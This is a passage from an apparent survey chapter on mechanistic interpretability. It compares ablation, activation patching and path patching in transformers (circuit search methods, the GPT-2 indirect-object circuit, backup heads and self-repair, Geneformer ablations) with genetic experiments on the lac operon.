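An ordinary ablation experiment starts in the top row, with both heads on, and turns one off. Turning off either head lowers the AND gate's output from 1 to 0, so both heads look important. The OR gate's output stays at 1, so neither head looks important. The additive gate's output falls by the ablated head's contribution.

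An experimenter can also start in the bottom row and restore one head. In a real model, this is activation patching from a clean run into a corrupted one, which interpretability researchers call denoising. They call ablation from the intact run noising. Restoring either head alone leaves the AND gate off but switches the OR gate on. The additive gate's output again changes by the head's contribution. The mating experiment of 1959 was a kind of denoising, because a working *i* gene entered a cell that had none and repression then appeared.

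Both procedures produce the same two middle rows but compare them with different baselines. Chen and colleagues use this difference to tell the gates apart. They label a connection an AND input if it matters only in the intact run, an OR input if it matters only in the corrupted run, and an additive input if it matters in both. In the toy network, this fills in the truth table. In a larger network, the procedures differ in more than the baseline, because all the other components carry clean values in one and corrupted values in the other.

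Ablating both heads together also distinguishes the gates. The change in output when both heads are off, minus the sum of the changes when each is off alone, is −1 − (−2) = 1 for the AND gate, −1 − 0 = −1 for the OR gate and −2.5 − (−2.5) = 0 for the additive gate. Geneticists make a similar comparison between double and single mutants. By this test, the distant *lac* operators, O2 and O3, behave roughly like the inputs to an OR gate.

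Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive a more general version of this comparison for small interventions. Suppose that two connections lead into the same component, and that intervening on them changes what it reads by Δ₁ and Δ₂. The interaction between the interventions is then approximately

Δ₁ᵀ*Q*Δ₂

where *Q* is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the task score curves around the intact input. When this term is not zero, separate scores for the two connections cannot fully describe their effect. The approximation can fail for an intervention as large as an ablation, though. When both heads of the toy OR gate are on, its output is flat, so *Q* is zero and the formula predicts no interaction. Yet turning off both heads switches the output off, and turning off one does nothing.

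### What automated searches recover

Testing connections by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the value on one connection at a time with the value from a corrupted input, and permanently removes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold. At the OR gate, ACDC removes the first head it tests, because the other head is enough to support the output. It then keeps the other head, because the output now depends on that head alone, so the order of the search determines which head is kept.

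EAP, a faster method, estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the score at the starting point. With both OR inputs on, the slope is zero, so EAP misses both. EdgePruning learns a weight for every connection while favouring small circuits, so its training does not reward keeping a second OR input. Chen and colleagues ran all three methods on the toy transformers. The table shows how many of the two inputs each method recovered.

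| Method | Starting run | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intact | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| EdgePruning | Intact | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| EAP | Intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ACDC | Corrupted | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EdgePruning | Corrupted | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EAP | Corrupted | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A circuit that lacks one input to an OR gate can still pass a common test called faithfulness, which checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's output when researchers ablate everything else. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and additive input but only one input to each OR gate, so a search for it tends to leave out backup inputs. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model ruins the behaviour. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR and additive input but only one input to each AND gate.

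Chen and colleagues also combined noising and denoising on GPT-2 small. Nobody has a full wiring diagram of that model, so they checked their labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little damage, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. These results fit the labels, but the check is not fully independent because interventions on single connections had helped to assign them.

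The combined method also gave more repeatable results. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 5,000 connections from 30 random seeds on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Pairs of ACDC circuits differed by an average of 127 more connections with noising alone than with the combined method. The gap was about 510 for EdgePruning and about 15 for EAP. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's output only about as well as the circuits from noising alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their method is better. Their labels also depend on giving the noising and denoising circuits equal numbers of connections. If one circuit is much larger, it will contain additive connections that the other lacks, and the rule will mislabel them as AND or OR.

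None of these three gates has an input that blocks another, as a repressor does. One gate that does is *s*(1 − *g*), in which *g* blocks the signal *s*. If *s* and *g* are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, the output is 0 in both runs. In the clean run, ablating *g* raises the output to 1 and ablating *s* leaves it at 0. In the corrupted run, restoring *s* raises the output to 1 and restoring *g* leaves it at 0. Chen and colleagues' rule would therefore label *g* an AND input and *s* an OR input, though both belong to the same gate.

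If the clean run instead has *s* at 1 and *g* at 0, and the corrupted run has the reverse, the same rule labels both as AND inputs. Even for an ordinary gate, swapping the clean and corrupted runs changes the label from AND to OR. The labels therefore depend on the chosen pair of runs and cannot replace the full table of outputs for *s* and *g*.

A search can also miss repressors if it scores only how well the model does the task, because removing a component that suppresses the right answer then looks harmless or even helpful. Earlier researchers had identified heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely. Conmy and colleagues' searches missed these heads when they scored the model's preference for that name. When the searches scored any change in the model's predictions, they found the heads only at very small thresholds.

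### Link-blocking mutants in a model of fly genes

In *Deciphering gene regulation from gene expression dynamics using deep neural network*, Shen, Petkova and colleagues (2018) used an intervention much like an idealised *lacO*ᶜ mutation to find which genes repress which. They trained a neural network to imitate four genes that help divide the early fruit fly embryo into regions along its length. At each time step, the network takes the current levels of the four genes' proteins and three inputs from the mother, and computes how fast each gene should make its protein. The training data covered 40 minutes of development in normal embryos and a single snapshot from each of two mutants.

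The trained network predicted the effects of other mutations well. To simulate losing a gene, Shen and colleagues set its protein to zero throughout. They then compared the positions of peaks and boundaries in gene expression with those in 13 real mutants. The network correctly predicted 152 of 166 such features and added 7 that real embryos do not have. For the correct predictions, the typical error in position was 4 percent of the embryo's length.

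Knocking out a gene removes all its effects at once. To isolate one effect, Shen and colleagues set gene B's protein to zero only in the calculation of gene A's production, and kept its true value everywhere else. They then ran the simulation forward. If A's level rose, they inferred that B inhibits A, and if it fell, that B activates A. Zeroing B in this way is the same operation as cutting the connection from *r* to *t*₁ in the four-part repressor network. Zero has a natural meaning here, the absence of a protein.

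Link-blocking was first tried on a simpler problem, a network of two genes trained so that one of them would respond to a change in a signal and then return to its earlier level. It revealed two arrangements that can each produce this behaviour: a negative feedback loop, and a pair of routes, one through which the signal raises the gene's output and one through which it lowers it. A direct plot of the network's function gave the same wiring, so in this case the method correctly described the network itself.

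For the fly genes, Shen and colleagues compared the inferred wiring with the wiring biologists had worked out over decades. All the inhibitory links between the four genes matched, but the network also had activating links that biologists do not recognise. In one of them, *Krüppel* activated *knirps*. In the fly, *Krüppel* inhibits *giant* and *giant* inhibits *knirps*, so *Krüppel* has an activating effect without a direct activating link. The network also made the opposite substitution, replacing a direct activation with a double negative. In the fly, a maternal protein called Bicoid directly activates two of the genes at the front of the embryo. In the trained network, another maternal protein, Cad, inhibited those genes instead, and Bicoid is known to inhibit Cad.

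Link-blocking describes the trained network, which may have learned a different way from the fly's to produce the same patterns, so these mismatches do not show that the method failed. Shen and colleagues supported this interpretation by blocking the unwanted links and retraining the network. The new network's wiring was almost the same as the fly's, apart from some genes that activated themselves, and the network predicted 149 of the 166 features, nearly as many as before. Two different wirings could therefore fit the training data and predict mutants about equally well. Even a model that left out *knirps* could fit and predict the other three genes quite well.

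Shen and colleagues also trained a network on data from an artificial gene circuit with very few links. The circuit collapsed when they removed either of two genes, but the trained network predicted that the remaining pattern would mostly survive. A model that closely imitates a system's normal behaviour can still respond differently when a part is missing, so an experimenter has to intervene on the original system to learn how it is controlled.

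### Transformers with built-in circuits

Researchers can build a transformer whose wiring they know by writing its algorithm first. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns a RASP program into transformer weights. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two such models. One reverses a list, and the other computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are *x*.

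ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation at any threshold above zero, but did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs. It also missed every component that depended only on position unless the position information in the corrupted inputs was scrambled. The repressor network in the worked example had the same problem when none of the reference inputs contained the signal, because the replacement value was identical to the original.

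Zero ablation's success here is a poor guide to what will work in trained models, because zero probably has a clearer meaning in a compiled program than in a model produced by ordinary training. Conmy and colleagues got the opposite result on a small language model trained on text and Python code, using a task that involved predicting variable names. With corrupted values, ACDC found a circuit of 98 connections whose predictions differed from the full model's by 0.67 on a standard measure of divergence. With zeros and the same threshold, it found a larger and less accurate circuit, with 177 connections and a divergence of 3.35.

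Conmy and colleagues also searched networks that should have no circuit to find. They shuffled the weights of a small model that can continue repeated sequences, which destroyed the ability, and then searched the shuffled network for a subset that would reproduce the original model's predictions. All the methods did much worse than on the trained network, but the one that ranks components by importance and the one that learns which to keep still improved the match somewhat. The researchers took this as a sign that these two methods are more likely to find circuits that do not exist.

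The weights of compiled models look unlike those of models that learn from data. InterpBench, a set of test models, addresses this with a new transformer for each Tracr model, trained to carry out the same computation. Training requires that swapping a component's value between inputs has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the program. It also penalises contributions from components outside the intended circuit. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained transformers. The same paper introduces an extension with 84 circuits and 163 components, each traced to the variable it implements. Researchers can use it to test explanations of what a component does, as well as whether it belongs to the circuit.

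Recent methods score high on these models. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on circuits with known answers, then used it to rank the connections in 16 held-out models. The median score was 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every true connection ranks above every false one. Another method, which learns separately for each model which connections preserve its output, reached 0.950. Because false connections usually far outnumber true ones, a score near 0.95 can still leave quite a few false connections near the top of the ranking.

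Most of the remaining errors are missed connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on 16 InterpBench cases. Missed connections made up about 81 percent of the errors for the paper's own method, 75 percent for a refined version of EAP and 72 percent for EAP. Overlooking inputs to OR gates would produce this pattern, but the breakdown does not separate the missed connections by type.

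InterpBench is also a favourable test for methods based on intervention, because its training enforces the property they rely on. Each part of the circuit corresponds to one variable, and replacing that part's value has a predictable effect. High scores show that the methods can find such parts where they exist, but ordinary training may not produce them. Tan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to these partly artificial models, and know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real model.

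### Many circuits for one behaviour

Benchmarks like these treat one circuit as the right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests would pick out only one circuit if someone checked every candidate. They trained very small networks on functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to enumerate every circuit.

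One common way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit first and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues called a circuit perfect if it gave the right answer on all their test inputs after they had removed everything else. They then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, and accepted a set of labels if the gates' values followed from one another in the same way as the neurons' activations.

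Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR computes "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", then checks that the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", then checks whether either is true. To test whether some neurons hold one of these intermediate values, a researcher copies their activations from one input into a run on another. If they do, the network's output should match the algorithm's output when the same value is swapped. A perfect score means that the outputs match for every swap.

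In the XOR network, 85 circuits were perfect. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the other approach, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

This can happen because the same neuron can be read as different logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. Either label can pass if the labels of later neurons fit with it. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller circuits with harmless extra parts, but choosing the smallest still left more than one explanation in these experiments.

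Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits.

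Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model does far more than four things, so the counts from single-task networks may not apply to it. But the problem also occurs on larger tasks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, the only ones they examined. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

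These results cast doubt on inferring a statement like "this neuron is the OR gate" from the effects of ablation. The effects themselves are definite, and anyone can reproduce them by setting the same neuron to zero in the same network. Researchers can rule out some candidate explanations by requiring more of each one. Hu and colleagues suggest asking where and when an intervention's effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should hardly change. Méloux and colleagues suggest, among other things, that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out as well as those it includes.

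Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether the two models' internal activations are about as similar to each other as to those of their own variants. To test the method, they wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 out of 1, and pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01. The method is promising for comparing models, but it requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so mistakes in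 finding the circuit can affect the result.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. If several explanations predict the model's behaviour and allow people to change it reliably, it may not matter which one they use. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Interpretability researchers have had a similar argument about interventions that might work by activating normally dormant pathways. Defenders of one such method replied that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

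The reply is persuasive when the competing explanations predict the same result for every intervention that anyone wants to make, as they do in physics. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted all passed the same tests, but they could predict different results for the next one. For example, i⁻ and oᶜ strains both make beta-galactosidase all the time, so someone who wanted only that could use either strain without knowing which it was. But someone who wanted to restore control of the enzyme by adding a working *i* gene would need to know, because that works only in the i⁻ strain.

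## Ablating components of trained transformers

Olsson and colleagues described removing an attention head as "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout. They asked how much of a model's in-context learning depends on induction heads, which continue patterns that have already appeared in a text. After a passage that mentions "Mrs Dursley" several times, an induction head raises the score for "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

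An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also carries the information that the previous token was "Mrs". The induction head finds a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token at that position.

### Two ways to remove a head

At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the current query with the keys at this position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into attention weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a final transformation, its output is

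Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

where *a*ⱼ is the weight on position *j* and *v*ⱼ is the value there. An earlier component can therefore influence a later head in two ways. It can change the values, which are what the head copies, or it can change the queries and keys, which determine where the head copies from.

In Olsson and colleagues' terms, a full ablation sets a head's output to zero and recomputes everything downstream. A pattern-preserving ablation also sets the output to zero, but holds every attention pattern at its value from an intact run. This removes the head's contribution to the final scores and to the values of later heads, but keeps its influence on where later heads attend.

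The choice between pattern-preserving and full ablation matters a great deal for questions of control. Suppose an early head only helps an induction head find the right position. A pattern-preserving ablation of the early head would show no effect, even though the induction head could not work without it. A full ablation would show the effect but not which route it took. Comparing the two results gives a rough estimate of how much of a head's influence passes through later attention patterns.

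Olsson and colleagues used the pattern-preserving version for their main results. In small models without feed-forward layers, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the time they formed until the end of training. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward layers, but the researchers were less sure that the heads accounted for most of it, because a feed-forward layer might normally use two heads and still work reasonably well with one. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, partly because of the computation required. They estimated that ablating every head in a model ten times larger takes about 21 times as much computation.

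Olsson and colleagues also tried supplying a missing step instead of removing a part. A one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads, because it has no earlier layer to supply information about which token came before each position. They changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position. With this change, one-layer models gained the in-context learning that they ordinarily lack, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. The ablations show that trained models rely on induction heads, and this experiment shows that making such heads possible is enough for a small model to learn the ability.

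In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described how his group tested what the heads do. They replaced attention patterns with simple rules and measured how much of the damage from ablation the rules prevented. The rule "attend to the previous token" prevented 99 percent of the damage for the earlier head. A simple matching rule prevented about 65 percent for the induction head, and allowing longer matches added another 10 percentage points. Each percentage measures how much of a head's effect, as measured by ablation, the proposed role explains.

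### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known attempt to trace control between heads is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studied the name-completion task that Li and Janson later used, in which GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to" with "Mary". The main measure was the score for the right name minus the score for the repeated name, which averaged 3.56. The right name scored higher than the repeated one in 99.3 percent of sentences, but this is a lenient test because it ignores every other word the model might prefer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model.

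Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and signal its earlier position. Four others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry this information to the end of the sentence. There they change the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers copy the attended name into the output.

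To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have kept any information they all shared, including that one name is repeated.

They found the S-inhibition heads by path patching. To test one head's effect on the name movers' queries, they:

1. ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, recording every head's output;
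2. ran the original again, taking the chosen head's output from the three-name version and holding all other heads at their original values;
3. recorded the queries that the name movers would compute in that run;
4. ran the original once more, replacing only the name movers' queries with the recorded ones.

Four heads stood out because altering their path into the queries sharply reduced the preference for the right name. When the researchers altered all four paths together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The feed-forward layers were recomputed normally in step 2, so these paths may run through them. The experiment therefore shows precisely where the influence arrives, but not which components it passes through on the way.

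The four heads might transmit the identity of the repeated name, its position, or both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that would change one or both signals, and copied the four heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The table gives the resulting score differences, where a negative number means that the model gave the wrong name the higher score.

| Identity signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
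|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals affect the score difference, but position has the larger effect. The formula 2.31*p* + 0.99*t* fits the six results with an average error of 7 percent of the normal score difference, where *p* is 1 or −1 for the original or inverted position, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted identity. With both inverted, the model scored "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it had scored "Mary" above "John".

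### How far the lac tests carry over

Patching the path into the name movers' queries resembles a *lacO*ᶜ mutation, since it changes how one target receives a signal without changing the sender. The inferences differ because the Paris group discovered that *lacO*ᶜ affects only the genes beside it, whereas in path patching the experimenter chooses in advance which connection to change. The experiments on GPT-2 small instead showed that these four paths have large effects and most others do not.

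Inverting the signals is closer to altering the repressor so that it recognises a different operator. The S-inhibition heads still act on the name movers, but they block the wrong name. An ablation could not have shown this, because a model that has lost the heads fails differently from one that has received the opposite signal.

None of the main experiments corresponds to combining iˢ with *lacO*ᶜ. To do that, Wang and colleagues could have inserted the inverted signals while holding the name movers' queries at their normal values. If the preference for "Mary" returned, the signals would have to act mainly through those queries. Otherwise, the S-inhibition heads could also be influencing the output by other routes. As related evidence, Wang and colleagues report that the two signals account for the whole average difference in the name movers' attention to the two names.

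There is a good case for calling this gating, in large part because of the architecture. A name mover multiplies the value at each position by an attention weight, so an S-inhibition head that lowers the weight on "John" reduces how much of that name's value reaches the name mover's output. This is the same multiplication as in the gate *s*(1 − *g*). One difference from the *lac* switch is that attention weights must add up to 1, so lowering the weight on "John" leaves more for other positions, including "Mary", whereas a repressor that shuts one operator does not thereby open another.

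### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once to check for others they had missed. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the score difference fell by only 5 percent. Path patching in the ablated model showed that other heads were now writing the right name. They selected the eight heads with the largest effects and called them backup name movers.

Four of the backup heads resemble ordinary name movers, two attend to both names about equally, and the other two mainly follow the repeated name. The heads that took over had contributed only slightly to the answer before the ablation. The heads that normally make the right name less likely, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, did so less strongly after the ablation, and one began to make the right name more likely.

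Ablating the name movers and checking only the model's answer would have made them seem nearly irrelevant, much as single mutations hid the roles of the *lac* operators O2 and O3. Similarly, the model could lose any one feed-forward layer except the first and still do the task well, but it failed when the researchers removed all the feed-forward layers after the first.

### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found such compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as GPT-2 small. The paper compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with all other layers held at their normal values. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and the later layers respond.

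Across 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though an ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that regrew its heads. Late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that answer was ablated. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

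McGrath and colleagues point out that ablating a component can have zero total effect for opposite reasons. Later parts of the network may always cancel what the component adds, so that it never influences the output. Or the component may normally supply the whole answer, and a backup replaces it when it is missing.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from training with dropout. *The Hydra Effect* found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for it, though dropout may still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can work without them, but they did not test this.

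Part of the repair in GPT-2 small has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require a replacement for the name movers to switch on. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied a head that lowers the score of a word when earlier components already predict it and the word has appeared in the text. If the name movers no longer promote "Mary", the head has less to suppress, so the score of "Mary" falls less than expected. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes the backup behaviour as partly a by-product of copy suppression.

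### The part and the response of the rest

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rearranged, the definition is

change in score = change in the head's direct effect + self-repair

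An ordinary ablation measures only the net effect of removing a head, after the rest of the network has compensated. A small effect could mean that the head does little, or that it does a lot but the network compensates well. Telling these cases apart also requires measuring the head's direct effect in the intact model.

During self-repair, the later heads use the same weights as before but respond to a different input. The network's rules have not changed, so ablation is still modular in Woodward's sense. The result correctly describes the damaged network, but it is harder to infer what the ablated head does in the intact network, because the other parts are no longer in the states they had there.

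Holding every later component at its normal value removes the response, but it can also hide the control that the experiment is meant to find. An S-inhibition head works by changing what name movers do, so freezing the name movers would hide its effect. Path patching is more useful for questions about gating because it freezes most heads and lets a chosen few respond.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating individual heads in several families of models, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. The model could compensate well for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes its prediction improved after the ablation. No fixed correction, such as multiplying every result by three, would therefore recover the true direct effects.

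Some self-repair even occurred when no later head or feed-forward layer could respond. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* that reflects the stream's overall size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and every remaining contribution grows. If ℓ is the original score and Δ*D* is the change in the head's direct effect, the score changes by

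(*S*/*S*′ − 1)ℓ + (*S*/*S*′)Δ*D*

Suppose the score is 15, a head directly adds 0.5 to it, and ablating the head makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30 percent of self-repair. The amount of rescaling depends on the type of ablation. They tested one head in the smaller Pythia-160M on the 2 percent of tokens where it mattered most. Rescaling amplified the remaining scores on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could raise the correct token's score even where the head had been helping, which would make the head look like a repressor by the logic of the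 constitutive mutants. Rescaling was the only possible cause of this increase.

### Layers that reverse each other

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the 2026 evidence closest to these measurements. It compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of openly available models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. Most of these models are from the 2024 generation, so the finding may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

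This correction happens during normal processing, without any ablation. To test whether one layer responds to another, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution up or down before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution strengthened the correction, and reducing it weakened the correction roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly replacing it. They caution that this replacement may be a separate form of self-repair.

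An analysis of individual directions helps explain why removing a layer can have little effect. Along some directions, when one layer added an extra unit, the next subtracted about one unit, leaving almost nothing. Along others, the next layer added about half a unit more. Ablating the first layer would therefore have little lasting effect along the first set of directions and an amplified effect along the second.

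The correction was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. The backup heads in GPT-2 small must therefore work in some other way, and models can compensate for damage by more than one mechanism.

### Heads that look like regulators

Two studies have applied ablation to Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million individual cells. Biologists hoped that its attention patterns would reveal which genes regulate which. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulators and their targets. The test was to predict which genes would change when experimenters turned down one gene, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction.

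| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 "regulatory" heads | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Removing the top-ranked heads never caused a statistically significant loss, while removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov checked that the ablations had worked and found that removing the top-ranked heads changed the model's outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. The top-ranked heads were clearly active, but their match to a list of known regulators did not show that the predictions depended on them.

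Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant information is spread redundantly across the network, but the result may instead reflect how the score was computed. The intact model's score of 0.704 is also the score Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablation scores came from that layer too, removing heads in later layers could not change them, and removing all the heads in layer 14 did leave the score at exactly 0.704. The heads that best match known regulation are concentrated in late layers, whereas random heads are more often in early layers, where removing them can disturb every later layer. Comparing the top-ranked heads with random heads from the same layers would help to settle this.

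The test also provides little information about regulation. Cell-to-cell variation in a gene's activity, which anyone can calculate without a model, predicted the affected genes with a score of 0.881.

### Removing components together

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov removed learned features from Geneformer in combination and measured the effect on features in a later layer. The results take the form of a redundancy ratio. For features A and B, it is

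effect of removing A and B together ÷ (effect of removing A + effect of removing B)

A ratio of 1 means the effects simply add up. An earlier companion study had found a median of 0.74 for 20 pairs of features linked to the same biological process. For seven such triplets, the average was 0.59. If each feature alone had an effect of 1, removing a pair would have an effect of 1.48 and removing a triplet about 1.77, so the third feature would add only 0.29.

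Kendiukhov takes the falling ratio as a sign of increasing redundancy. But a name mover and its backup would give a ratio above 1, because removing either alone has little effect and removing both has a much larger one. An AND gate gives a ratio below 1, because losing one input already stops the output. A ratio below 1 can also occur when several features push the same later feature in the same direction and there is a limit to how much that feature can change.

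Of 5,000 combined effects that Kendiukhov examined across the triplets, 94 percent were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and only seven were larger. The features overlap in their influence, but there is almost no sign that they stand in for one another. Gates that need several features at once would also produce combined effects smaller than the sum, so the results do not rule them out, although the paper concludes that they do. Telling these explanations apart would require restoring features one at a time as well as removing them.

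### Circuits after further training

A geneticist can map a gene in one strain and expect to find it in the same place many generations later. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits are as stable when a model is trained further. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging whether a review is positive, and searched for the circuit repeatedly during training. To measure how far the circuit had shifted, they added up how much the causal effect of each connection had changed.

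The circuits shifted substantially, the attention parts much more than the feed-forward parts, even on tasks the models had already mastered, including those with 100 percent accuracy from the start. A model's behaviour can therefore stay the same while the components responsible for it change. This is a problem for methods that locate a skill in a model and then train only those components, because the skill might have moved elsewhere if training had not been restricted to them.

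Some of the movement may come from the search for circuits. When the researchers compared circuits found from different samples of the same data, the attention parts agreed less well than the feed-forward parts. A search that gives somewhat different results for an unchanged model will show some movement in any model. This probably exaggerates the contrast between attention and feed-forward components, though it need not account for all of it.

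Ablation results can be more stable during a single model's original training. Olsson and colleagues' small models relied on induction heads from the time those heads formed until training ended. An ablation finding applies to the weights that were tested, and researchers have to repeat the experiment after retraining to know whether it still holds.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit explains

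When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit, the circuit reproduced 87 percent of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. A high score does not show that a circuit includes every important head, since a smaller circuit came even closer to the full model without the backup and negative heads, which matter when other heads fail.

In a harder test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads removed were random sets or a whole class such as the name movers. But although the circuit describes the intact model fairly well, a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the model's normal preference of 3.56.

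The circuit did support one useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

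No comparable figure exists for language models in general. The percentage depends on the task, the measure and the value that replaces each ablated component, so results for different circuits are hard to combine. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the late-2026 survey, proposes a standard way to evaluate such claims but still lists incompleteness among the field's open problems.

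## What could play the part of a gene in a network

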